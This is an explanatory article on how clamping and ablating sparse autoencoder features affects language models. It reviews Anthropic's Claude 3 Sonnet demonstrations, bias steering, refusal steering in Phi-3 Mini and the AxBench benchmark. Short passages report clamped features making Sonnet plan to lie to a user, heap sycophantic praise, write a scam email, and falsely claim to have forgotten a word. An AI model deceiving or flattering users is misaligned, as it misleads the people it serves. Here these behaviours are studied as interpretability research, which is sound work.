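# Why clamping sparse autoencoder features changes language models more than ablating them

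## How features are steered, clamped and ablated

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features or latents, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as a city or a kind of coding error. Forcing one feature to a high value can greatly change what the model writes. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this to a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Setting a feature to zero often changes very little, which seems odd, since if raising a feature changes the model's behaviour, we would expect setting it to zero to matter too.

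### The residual stream and the sparse autoencoder

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, reduces a layer to a sum of three terms:

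$$h_{\text{after}} = h_{\text{before}} + A + M.$$

Here $h_{\text{before}}$ and $h_{\text{after}}$ are the vectors at one position before and after the layer. The attention term $A$ brings in information from other positions, and the MLP term $M$ is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. The equation leaves out normalisation, which in most transformers rescales the vector before a layer processes it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

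Layers only add to the residual stream, so the stream carries a vector added at a middle layer directly to the output. The vector also changes the inputs to later layers, and therefore what those layers compute.

Write $x$ for the residual stream vector at one token. The encoder half of an SAE computes an activation for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature's activation never falls below zero. The decoder half rebuilds the vector from those activations:

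$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training reduces the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while penalising the activations, and the penalty keeps nearly all of them at zero. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, and in all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

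The reconstruction is never perfect. What it misses is the reconstruction error,

$$e = x - \hat{x},$$

and this can be a large piece of the activation. Templeton and colleagues report that their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. That leaves up to 35% unexplained, which means an error with a typical length of as much as 0.6 times the typical spread of the activations around their mean.

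A feature's activation gives the distance it moves the vector only if its decoder direction has length one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes how to convert any trained SAE to this form without changing its reconstructions, by dividing each decoder direction by its length and multiplying the corresponding encoder output by the same number. A feature with an activation of 4 then contributes a vector of length 4. The formulas and numbers below assume decoder directions of length one.

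### Steering, clamping and ablation

Steering is any edit that pushes the activation along a feature's decoder direction, up or down. The plainest version adds a fixed multiple of the direction:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_j.$$

The push is the same on every token, whatever the feature was doing there.

Clamping instead fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value $c$. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the procedure, which they take from Templeton and colleagues. They run the encoder on $x$, compute the error $e$ and set it aside, overwrite $f_j$ with $c$, run the decoder on the altered list of activations, and add $e$ back. Every term of the decoder's sum except the $j$-th is the same before and after, so the whole procedure comes down to

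$$x' = x + \big(c - f_j(x)\big)\, d_j.$$

Ablation is the case $c = 0$:

$$x' = x - f_j(x)\, d_j.$$

It subtracts whatever the feature was contributing and does nothing further. Joint ablation subtracts the contributions of several features at once.

Negative clamping sets $c$ below zero, a value the encoder never produces. Some papers also call this ablation, which makes comparisons confusing. Negative clamping removes the feature's contribution and then subtracts more of the feature's direction, so unlike ablation, it can also cancel content that other features carry along similar directions.

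Adding the error back may look like a technicality, and *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes it as optional. Without it, though, the new vector is

$$x' = x - e + \big(c - f_j(x)\big)\, d_j,$$

and the experimenter has made two edits, one of which deletes everything that the SAE failed to capture. The deletion alone does damage. Anthropic's researchers measured how much of a small four-layer model's performance survives when the reconstruction replaces the residual stream, on a scale where 100% means no loss of accuracy in predicting text. Their SAEs scored between 84% and 96%, with the sparser ones at the lower end. A large clamp might swamp damage of that order. An ablation is usually a small edit, and the missing error could easily account for most of its apparent effect, or produce an effect on tokens where the feature was not active at all.

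Ablating a feature while keeping the error $e$ leaves in place any part of the concept contained in $e$. Keeping $e$ is still better for comparing clamping with ablation, because the two then differ only in the value of $c$.

The choice between adding and clamping matters less at extreme values than at modest ones. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses addition because the same clamp can raise or lower a feature, depending on its original value. A clamp at 5 raises a feature that was at 0 and lowers one that was at 8. A clamp at ten times the feature's maximum activation can only raise it, but some studies use much lower values. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) clamps hazard features to one or two times their mean activation across true-positive cases. Clamping a feature to its mean suppresses it wherever it was already above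 that mean.

Templeton and colleagues typically tried values between −10 and 10 times a feature's maximum activation over the SAE's training data. They found that interesting results usually required values outside the range the feature takes without intervention, while values around 100 times the maximum made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. They suspect, but did not test, that a single feature needs such large values because it normally fires together with several related ones.

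The number of positions edited also differs between experiments. Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature at every token position for steering, but for ablation they set a feature to zero at one position at a time and measured the effect on the next-token prediction. Their steering and ablation results therefore differ in how many positions were edited as well as in the value the feature was set to.

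### A worked example of intervention size

In this invented example, a feature has a maximum activation of 10. Its activation is 4 on one token and 0 on another. The table shows how far each edit moves the activation vector.

| Edit | Feature at 4 | Feature at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation (set to 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Doubling (set to twice its current value) | 4 | 0 |
| Clamp to the maximum (10) | 6 | 10 |
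| Clamp to ten times the maximum (100) | 96 | 100 |
| Negative clamp to −5 times the maximum (−50) | 54 | 50 |

On the first token, clamping the feature to 100 moves its activation 24 times as far as ablating it does. If the rest of the network responded in proportion to that distance, clamping would have 24 times the effect, even with no redundancy or compensation in the model. We can therefore infer little about whether the model relies on the feature just from seeing that clamping does more than ablation.

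Intervention size is the distance an intervention moves the activation vector, divided by the vector's normal length. If that length is 50, the ablation moves the vector by 8% of its length and the clamp moves it by 192%. The clamp also weakens the rest of the activation, because the normalisation step rescales the lengthened vector. If the rest of the activation is at right angles to the feature's direction, the clamped vector has a length of about 112, and rescaling it to 50 shrinks everything else in it, including the other features, to a little under half its former strength.

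A fairer comparison uses edits that move the vector the same distance. In a preliminary experiment in the *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey took tokens on which a feature was active and multiplied its activation by either 0 or 2. Both edits move the vector by the feature's current activation, but in opposite directions.

Ablating a feature sets it to 0, so it does nothing on tokens where the feature is already inactive, which is nearly all of them for any given feature. In the smallest SAE of Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 of about a million features are active per token, so the average feature is active on fewer than three tokens in ten thousand. Ablating a feature over ordinary text therefore leaves most tokens unchanged, while clamping it acts on every token. The bridge demonstration used a prompt on which the bridge feature was inactive, so ablating the feature there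 could not have changed the output.

Zero is also an ordinary value for an SAE feature, unlike for most parts of a network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) prefers replacing a component's output with its average over setting it to zero, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. For an SAE feature, zero means that the feature is off, as it is almost all the time. Ablation therefore puts the feature in its usual state, though perhaps in an unusual combination with other features, while clamping it at ten times its maximum gives the later layers a value they have never received.

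### Sufficient and necessary features

Clamping and ablation also test different properties. A feature is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it produces the behaviour in the tested contexts, and necessary if removing it stops the behaviour there. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other and illustrate this with two logic gates.

If a behaviour appears when either feature A or feature B is active, switching on either one produces it on a prompt where both are off, so each feature is sufficient. Neither is necessary, because on a prompt where both are on, the behaviour stops only if both are ablated. If a behaviour instead requires A and B together, ablating either one stops it, so each is necessary, but switching on only one when both are off has no effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) analyses this second case and points out that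 a search that restores one component at a time will discard the first as irrelevant, because restoring it alone changes nothing.

Real networks add numbers instead of using clean gates, but addition alone can produce both patterns. In another invented example, the behaviour is that the model prefers one next token over another, which happens when the logit difference, the gap between the two tokens' scores, is positive. Each feature adds 4 to this difference when active at its usual level of 4, and the rest of the prompt contributes a fixed amount.

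| Contribution of the rest of the prompt | Neither active | One active | Both active | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | +1 | +5 | A or B |
| −5 | −5 | −1 | +3 | A and B |

The features and their contributions are the same in both rows. Only the surrounding text differs, and this changes whether each feature is sufficient or necessary. Ablating A lowers the logit difference by 4 in both rows, but a study that counts changed answers would find an effect only in the second.

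The second row also shows how a strong clamp can mislead. At its usual level, A alone is not sufficient. If we clamp A to 100 and its contribution grows in proportion, it adds 100 to the difference, which outweighs the −5. We would then record A as sufficient, even though it is sufficient only at values it never takes naturally.

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves a general version of this mismatch. In the model that Khemais studies, component $i$ adds $\alpha_i(x)\,v_i$ to the residual stream, and a linear readout, whose sign is the decision, gives the direction $v_i$ a weight $\beta_i$. Copying the component's activation from input $x_A$ into a run on input $x_B$ (activation patching) moves the readout by

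$$\beta_i\big(\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)\big),$$

while ablating the component on $x_B$ moves it by

$$-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B).$$

The effect of inserting a component depends on the contrast between two inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends on its current level, and neither quantity bounds the other. Khemais constructs pairs of inputs on which inserting any single component flips the decision and ablating any single component does not, even though the model has no repair mechanism. The proof assumes that components add up without interacting, and its ablations edit weights, whereas SAE studies edit activations. The experiments use small transformers trained on synthetic tasks. The work establishes that redundancy alone can produce the asymmetry, but not how often it does so in large language models.

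Researchers often treat evidence that components can change a behaviour as evidence that they are necessary for it, without noticing the difference. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the usual form of this mistake, in which researchers change a behaviour by intervening on some components and then call those components the mechanism for it. Other routes to the same behaviour may exist. Showing that the components were necessary on a particular input requires a separate test of what the model would have done without them.

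Sufficiency and necessity hold only for the contexts tested. This restriction matters more than usual for SAE features because the two tests tend to use different contexts. Researchers mostly clamp a feature on prompts where it is inactive, to see whether the behaviour appears, but they can learn something from ablating it only on prompts where it is active. A bridge feature could be sufficient to make a model talk about the bridge in a conversation about cooking but unnecessary for answering a question about San Francisco, and the two findings would not contradict each other.

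## Demonstrations in which clamping a feature induces behaviour

Anthropic published the Claude 3 Sonnet study in May 2024 and posted it to arXiv in May 2026. In 2023 the company's researchers had used an SAE to find interpretable features in a one-layer transformer, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a large commercial model. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet. For each feature they wanted to interpret, they tried to show that its concept is present in the text when the feature is active, and that changing the feature's activation changes the output in a matching way. They used clamping to test the second claim, which needed its own test because a feature could respond reliably to a concept and still have no effect on what the model writes.

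### Clamping features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds most strongly to mentions of the bridge, in several languages and in images, and more weakly to similar bridges and nearby landmarks. Sonnet identified itself as the bridge when this feature was clamped to 10 times its maximum activation. Clamping a transit infrastructure feature, which responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, to 5 times its maximum had a milder effect. In an example quoted in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026), Sonnet was asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. Its normal answer was "1. Walk.", but with the feature clamped it answered "1. Walk across the bridge".

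The experiments on code are more informative because the correct output is clear. One feature responds to a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in English prose. It also responds to division by zero and to invalid inputs, so Templeton and colleagues read it as a feature for errors in code. When they gave Sonnet a Python session containing a correct function and clamped the feature to 3 times its maximum, Sonnet wrote an error message.

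The researchers also clamped the feature to −5 times its maximum on a session in which the function did contain the misspelling. Sonnet normally predicts an error message there, but under the clamp it predicted 3, the result the function would have returned without the bug. When the researchers added one more input prompt to the end of the session, Sonnet rewrote the function with the spelling corrected. They call this last result "somewhat delicate" because it depends on details of the prompt.

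The suppression came from clamping the error feature to a negative value, not from ablating it. On a token where the feature's activation lies between zero and its maximum, a clamp at −5 times the maximum moves the vector at least six times as far as ablation would. The broken code would have been a good place to try ablation, since the feature stayed active almost continuously after the misspelling appeared. The result does not show whether Sonnet would still have predicted the error with the feature at zero.

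The addition feature responds to functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. The researchers clamped it to 5 times its maximum while Sonnet worked out the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Sonnet gave 3 instead of 2 and said that the function returns the sum of its inputs. This effect is more specific than making Sonnet mention a bridge, because the clamp changed only the operation in the task.

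The study contains many more demonstrations, at strengths that vary a good deal from one feature to the next.

| Feature | Clamp, in multiples of its maximum | What Sonnet then wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5 | A C program that overflows a buffer and never frees its memory |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Extravagant praise for a user who claimed to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Secrecy | 5 | A plan, in its scratchpad, to lie to the user |
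| Scam emails | 10 | A scam email that it normally declines to write |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Racist text alternating with condemnation of that text |
| AI assistant | −2 | An answer in which it called itself a person |

The researchers chose these cases, and they note that their main examples are unusually easy to interpret and do not represent the features in general. Their one comparison with another steering method used seven features that had already steered Sonnet successfully, so the other method could at best match them. For each concept, the researchers built a direction by subtracting the model's average activation on a few unrelated examples from its average on a few related ones. These directions worked about as well as the features in two cases and failed in five.

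### Ablations in the same study

In the same paper, Templeton and colleagues used ablation for a different purpose, to find which features Sonnet uses to predict a particular next token. In one prompt, John says that he wants to be alone, and the text ends with "John feels". They scored each feature by how much ablating it changed the logit difference between "sad" and "happy". The two highest-scoring features were one that responds to someone's need to be alone, which was active from the word "alone" onwards, and one that responds to sadness, which was active on "John feels". Sonnet seems to have partly inferred John's mood by the middle layer while still retaining what he had said.

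The other prompt asks for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which requires several steps. The researchers measured the logit difference between "Sacramento", the correct answer, and "Albany". The five features with the largest ablation effects respond to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The researchers then changed the question to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers features kept their large effects, while the California and Los Angeles features now had little effect. This suggests that the ablations identified the features each question required, not just any features connected with Bryant.

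A feature's activation strength was a poor guide to its importance. Only three of the ten most active features on the Sacramento prompt were among the ten with the largest ablation effect. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th. On the prompt about John, some of the most active features tracked details of the wording, such as the "be" in "want to be". A researcher who ablated the ten most active features on the Sacramento prompt and found little change would have missed most of the features with the largest effect.

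A quantity called attribution did much better, with eight of its top ten features also in the top ten by ablation. Attribution estimates the effect of an ablation without running one. If $g$ is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the residual stream, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$a_i = f_i(x)\,(g \cdot d_i).$$

Ablation moves the vector by $-f_i(x)\,d_i$, so if the rest of the network were linear, the logit difference would fall by exactly $a_i$. On the John and Sacramento prompts, the measured ablation effects had a correlation of about 0.81 with attribution and 0.12 with activation. Squared, these correlations mean that attribution accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the effects and activation for little more than 1%. A linear estimate therefore works fairly well when a feature moves only from its natural level to zero, but there is no reason to expect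 it to work as well when the feature is clamped at ten times its maximum.

Two prompts are very little evidence, and the researchers describe the Sacramento example as "somewhat cherry-picked". With other baseline tokens, they found that the top features were sometimes only loosely related to the answer, such as features for trivia questions or for places in general. On some other prompts, the important features mostly reflected the input or the output and showed no interesting intermediate steps.

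### Why the two sets of results have no common scale

Comparing the bridge example with the Sacramento prompt does not establish that clamping has a larger effect than ablation. None of the features named in the two ablation examples appears among the clamping demonstrations. The contexts and the number of positions edited also differed, and the researchers judged clamping by reading whole passages of generated text, but ablation by the change in one logit difference.

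The difference in outcome measure can exaggerate the contrast even when the underlying effects are equally small. Suppose, as an invented example, that a clamp raises the probability of a bridge-related word from zero to 2% at each token. On a next-token measure, this is a slight change. Over a passage of 100 tokens, though, the chance that at least one such word appears is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%,$$

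if we treat the tokens as independent. They are not really independent, and this probably makes the effect larger, because once the word "bridge" is in the text, the model continues from a text about bridges. A one-position ablation scored on the next token has no such opportunity to build up.

A large effect on the logits may not change the answer if the logit for "Sacramento" starts out much higher than the one for "Albany". A fair comparison would require clamping and ablating the same feature on the same prompts and scoring both the same way.

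### Steering 29 features related to social bias

The demonstrations also left it unclear how reliably steering works over hundreds of questions, and how much it reduces the model's capabilities. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), by Esin Durmus and colleagues, reports a more systematic test on the same model. The researchers took 29 features related to social bias and political ideology from the SAE with 34 million features. They measured bias with BBQ, a question-answering benchmark that covers nine kinds of social bias, and with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. They measured capability with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and PubMedQA, which asks questions about biomedical research.

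The researchers varied the steering factor from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU stayed close to normal for all 29 features between −5 and 5, and fell sharply outside that range. Results on PubMedQA were similar. The researchers were surprised that the same range worked for every feature, because the strengths used in the earlier demonstrations had varied so much.

"Evaluating Feature Steering" refers readers to the Sonnet study for the details of steering, and that study measures steering strength in multiples of a feature's maximum activation. If the units are the same, the code-error and addition clamps fall within the safe range, while the Golden Gate Bridge, scam email and hate speech clamps fall well outside it. In that case, some of the most striking demonstrations used strengths at which the model was probably already losing general ability. Durmus et al. (2024) give an example in their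 *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*. They asked Sonnet to complete a sentence about a nurse while steering a feature for awareness of gender bias. At a factor of 5, it completed the sentence with "she" and added a remark about the history of nursing, but at 12 it ignored the sentence and talked about the shortage of men in elementary teaching.

Within the safe range, steering many features had the effects their labels suggest. Anthropic's researchers found that moving an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, while the same change to a left-wing ideology feature lowered it by 47% (both apparently percentage points). Steering a feature for multiple perspectives from 0 to 5 reduced the overall BBQ bias score by about 3% and the age-bias score by 17%.

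The off-target effects were sometimes as large as the intended ones. The gender-bias feature raised the gender-bias score by 10% across the safe range and the age-bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs increased them by only 3.9%. A researcher who chose the immigration feature by its label and steered with it could easily have concluded that features have little influence on answers about immigration.

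These side effects may not be a fault of the features. Durmus et al. also tried prompts that gave Sonnet a position on abortion, and its share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16.3% to 51.45% depending on the prompt. The model may associate views on abortion with views on immigration, in which case any method that shifts one would tend to shift the other. The comparison covered only a few prompts, and the benchmark AxBench later compared steering with prompting on a larger scale.

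The researchers steered by addition, so a factor of 0 leaves the model unmodified, and none of these results is an ablation even though the range includes zero. A change measured from −5 to 5 combines negative steering with amplification, so it doesn't show what the feature contributed at its natural level. The researchers list zeroing out a feature's direction among the methods they did not explore. The measurements are also noisy, because the researchers estimated each answer's probability from only 10 samples per question.

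Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, conclude that SAEs may help identify where a clinical model relies improperly on demographic information, but that steering is only marginally useful for reducing the bias on realistic tasks.

### Amplifying refusal in Phi-3 Mini

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested whether clamping could make a model safer. They used Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already had extensive safety training, and an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after its sixth layer. To find candidate features, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active while it refused. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. They then clamped the candidates to an activation of 12 on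 a sample of 250 questions and kept the feature that increased refusals most consistently.

This procedure selects a feature by its effect on the output, whereas the bias study selected features by the text that activates them, so clamping should be more likely to induce the behaviour here. The values 10 and 12 are raw activations, not multiples of the feature's maximum, so they cannot be compared with the strengths used on Sonnet.

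The researchers tested the chosen feature on WildGuard, which contains harmful and harmless prompts, many of them adversarial, and on Crescendo, an attack that leads a model towards a harmful answer over several turns.

| Measure | Unsteered | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
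| Crescendo attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The safety gains were large and extended well beyond the Molotov prompt used to find the feature. At a clamp of 12, Crescendo's success rate at obtaining malware fell from about 80% to 40%. A clamp of 10, however, slightly increased the success rate on one of the five topics. With a system prompt that told the model to consider safety, the average success rate was 29.4%, slightly lower than with either clamp.

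Without steering, Phi-3 Mini refused harmful WildGuard prompts 52 percentage points more often than harmless ones. At a clamp of 10 the gap was 50 points, and at 12 it was 28. Clamping the feature made the model refuse more prompts of both kinds, and at 12 it also made the model considerably worse at telling them apart. So clamping the feature is sufficient to produce refusals, but the experiment gives no evidence that the feature encodes which prompts should be refused.

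The losses on the other benchmarks are harder to explain. At a clamp of 12, accuracy fell by more than half on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. Performance also fell on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The researchers found no case of the model refusing a benchmark question, so over-refusal does not explain the losses. They suggest that refusal features may be entangled with general abilities. A push of that size might also have done similar damage in any direction. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing the clamp with pushes of equal length in random directions, across a range of strengths.

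### How fragile the effects are

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on a publicly available model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using a public set of SAEs, one for each of its 32 layers. They reproduced the basic results. A coffee feature in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and steering it with a coefficient of 2 changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. A coefficient of −2 removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast. These coefficients multiply the feature's vector directly, so a coefficient of 2 does not mean twice the feature's maximum activation.

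Steering tended to work best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to produce chaotic text, and in late layers it tended to have little effect. Ronge and colleagues describe this pattern as a qualitative impression, not a systematic measurement. Three features in layers 6, 19 and 29 had the same automatically generated label, "references to coffee", but responded to different text and had different effects on the output.

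Changing the clamping strength could also change which answer the model gave. With a tennis feature at a coefficient of 1, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee made the model name coffee at 5, but at 6 and 8 it first named hot tea, and by 8 its grammar had begun to fail. A feature labelled as pigeon-related never made the model name a pigeon. Asked for an example of a bird, the model switched from a hummingbird to an American robin, and it gave the robin at coefficients of 2, 5 and 10.

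Some failures came from inaccurate labels. The layer-29 feature labelled as referring to coffee responded to the letters "coff". When the researchers steered it to −20 on a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided the word "coffin" and wrote about a casket. The clamp worked, but it acted on a spelling rather than a concept. Another feature responded to the word "coffee" only in some contexts, such as after "cup of", and also responded to "cup of poison". Someone who looked only at coffee prompts would have missed both problems.

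Ronge and colleagues present these failures as individual examples. They report using one random seed and continuations of 70 tokens, with some randomness in the choice of each token. A change from baseball to soccer could easily be ordinary variation, since almost any small disturbance might make the model switch from one popular sport to another. The failures show that feature steering cannot be relied on without checking each case, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

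The paper also raises a fair objection to Anthropic's safe range of steering factors. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, shows when steering does damage, but a feature could pass it by having no effect at all. The bias results answer this objection for some of the 29 features, which changed the model's answers within the safe range. For a feature with no measured effect on its intended target, a normal MMLU score would not be evidence in favour of steering.

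### What a demonstration can establish

A successful clamp shows that a feature is sufficient for a behaviour in the tested context and at the tested strength. This is causal evidence, which a list of texts that activate the feature cannot provide. How far the result generalises depends on how many prompts the researchers tried. They tested the refusal feature on hundreds of prompts, whereas the evidence for the bridge feature's best-known effect is a demonstration.

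Inducing a behaviour by clamping a feature does not show that the model uses the feature in the same way when left alone. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation, and Sonnet produced racist text. They caution that this does not mean Sonnet would write such text in normal operation.

Inducing a behaviour by clamping a feature also doesn't show that the behaviour depends on that feature. In one experiment, researchers told Sonnet to forget a word, and it normally claimed falsely that it had. When they clamped a feature for internal conflict to twice its maximum, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it cannot forget. Clamping a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer, so more than one feature could induce it. Similarly, the search in the Phi-3 Mini experiments found five features that affect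 refusal. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* counts a feature as mediating a behaviour if intervening on it reliably changes the behaviour, even when other features can do the same.

Ronge and colleagues describe a stricter standard using an example from Freiesleben's philosophical work, in which one part of a network represents addition. That part must be active whenever the network adds, and removing it must leave the network unable to solve addition problems it could solve before. Sonnet's addition feature partly meets this standard. It is active on functions that add, and its attribution is among the ten highest when Sonnet runs code that includes an addition. Clamping it also makes Sonnet add where it should multiply. The Sonnet study does not report whether Sonnet could still add with the feature set to zero.

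## Benchmarks of feature steering against prompting and probes

Anthropic's researchers chose their Sonnet demonstrations by hand, so the results give little evidence of how well a typical feature steers. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested hundreds of features without selecting them for their effects, and compared them with simpler methods such as asking the model to mention a concept. AxBench has two tasks, recognising texts that contain a concept (concept detection) and making the model write about the concept (steering).

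### How AxBench makes its concepts and texts

Wu and colleagues used the instruction-tuned 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They worked on the residual stream at layers 10 and 20 of the smaller model and layers 20 and 31 of the larger one. The public collection Gemma Scope provides SAEs for these layers, although those for the smaller model come from its base version, before instruction tuning. The website Neuronpedia gives a short description of each feature, and language models wrote most of these descriptions.

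The researchers treated each of 500 descriptions per layer as a concept. Some are specific, such as terms related to roots in mathematics. Others are as vague as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities".

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the positive examples by answering ordinary instructions while working the concept into each answer. Gemma wrote the negative examples by answering instructions normally. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive, and about 72 test examples. The test set also included hard negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in a different sense. For a concept about rivers, a hard negative might mention a bank that lends money.

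The SAE needs no training examples, because each description already belongs to a feature. The competing methods learn from the examples:

- Difference-in-means subtracts one average activation from another, as in Anthropic's comparison on Sonnet.
- A linear probe learns the direction that best separates activations on the two kinds of example.
- A supervised steering vector is the vector that, when added to the activations, makes the positive answers as probable as possible.
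- ReFT-r1, a method that Wu and colleagues introduce, trains one direction to detect the concept and steer towards it at the same time.
- Fine-tuning changes the model itself, either through all its weights or through a small add-on. LoRA, for example, learns a compact correction to the weights, while LoReFT learns an edit to the activations.

For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to bring up the concept even where it seemed out of place.

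### How AxBench scores detection and steering

In the detection task, each method scores every token in a text, and AxBench combines these scores into one for the whole text. For an SAE, a token's score is the feature's activation. AxBench measures success by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

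In the steering task, the SAE and the other direction-based methods add a multiple of their direction to the residual stream while Gemma answers everyday requests. For an SAE feature, the multiple is a steering factor times the feature's maximum activation. Wu and colleagues tried 14 factors between 0.2 and 5 on ten requests per concept. They used five requests to choose the best factor for each concept and reported the results on the other five.

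GPT-4o-mini then judged each response, giving 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporates the concept ($C$), how closely it relates to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The combined score is the harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. The invented ratings below show what this does as steering gets stronger.

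| Steering | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Strong | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| Very strong | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

The response in the last row mentions both the concept and the topic of the request, but in broken text. With an ordinary mean, it would score as high as the strong but readable response above it, but its harmonic mean is zero. Wu and colleagues included fluency because a model could otherwise score well with fragments of relevant words.

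One of the paper's examples asks Gemma to explain natural selection while steering it toward the concept of positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. The prompted model compared natural selection to an artist refining a sculpture, and its output was rated 1, 2 and 2, for a combined score of 1.5. With the SAE feature at a factor of 4, Gemma wrote that natural selection "was a resounding success" and praised the number of participants. The feature clearly changed the output, but it made Gemma describe a biological process as if it were an event.

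### Results on the two tasks

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
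| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Averaged over the four layers, prompting steered best, and its lead over the SAEs was wider on the larger model. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while the SAEs scored below 0.2 on both.

The SAE's average steering score of 0.165 means that at most 16.5% of its responses scored above zero, because the lowest combined score above zero is 1, for ratings of 1, 1 and 1. At least five responses in six failed completely on the concept, the instruction or fluency, even though the researchers had chosen the best factor for each concept. By similar reasoning, prompting must have scored above zero on at least 45% of its responses.

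AxBench measures useful control over the output, so a feature can score zero even when steering with it greatly changes what the model writes. A feature gets zero if it reduces the model to nonsense or makes it write fluently about something other than the feature's label. The low scores are still evidence against treating the Golden Gate Bridge feature as typical.

Methods that detect a concept well are often poor at producing it. The linear probe came within 0.002 of the best detection score but steered worse than the SAE. Wu and colleagues also used the training examples to find the feature that best detected each concept, instead of using the feature labeled with the concept's description. This improved detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The improvement in detection suggests that many descriptions are attached to features that are not the best match for them.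 A probe can use anything that correlates with a concept, but a steering direction only works if later layers respond to it in the right way.

In AxBench, difference-in-means beat the SAEs, reversing the result of Anthropic's small comparison on Sonnet. The setup of the Sonnet comparison favoured the features, whereas AxBench used ordinary features and gave difference-in-means 144 examples. Even so, difference-in-means had only a modest advantage, winning about 60% of the concept-by-concept comparisons, with ties counted as half a win.

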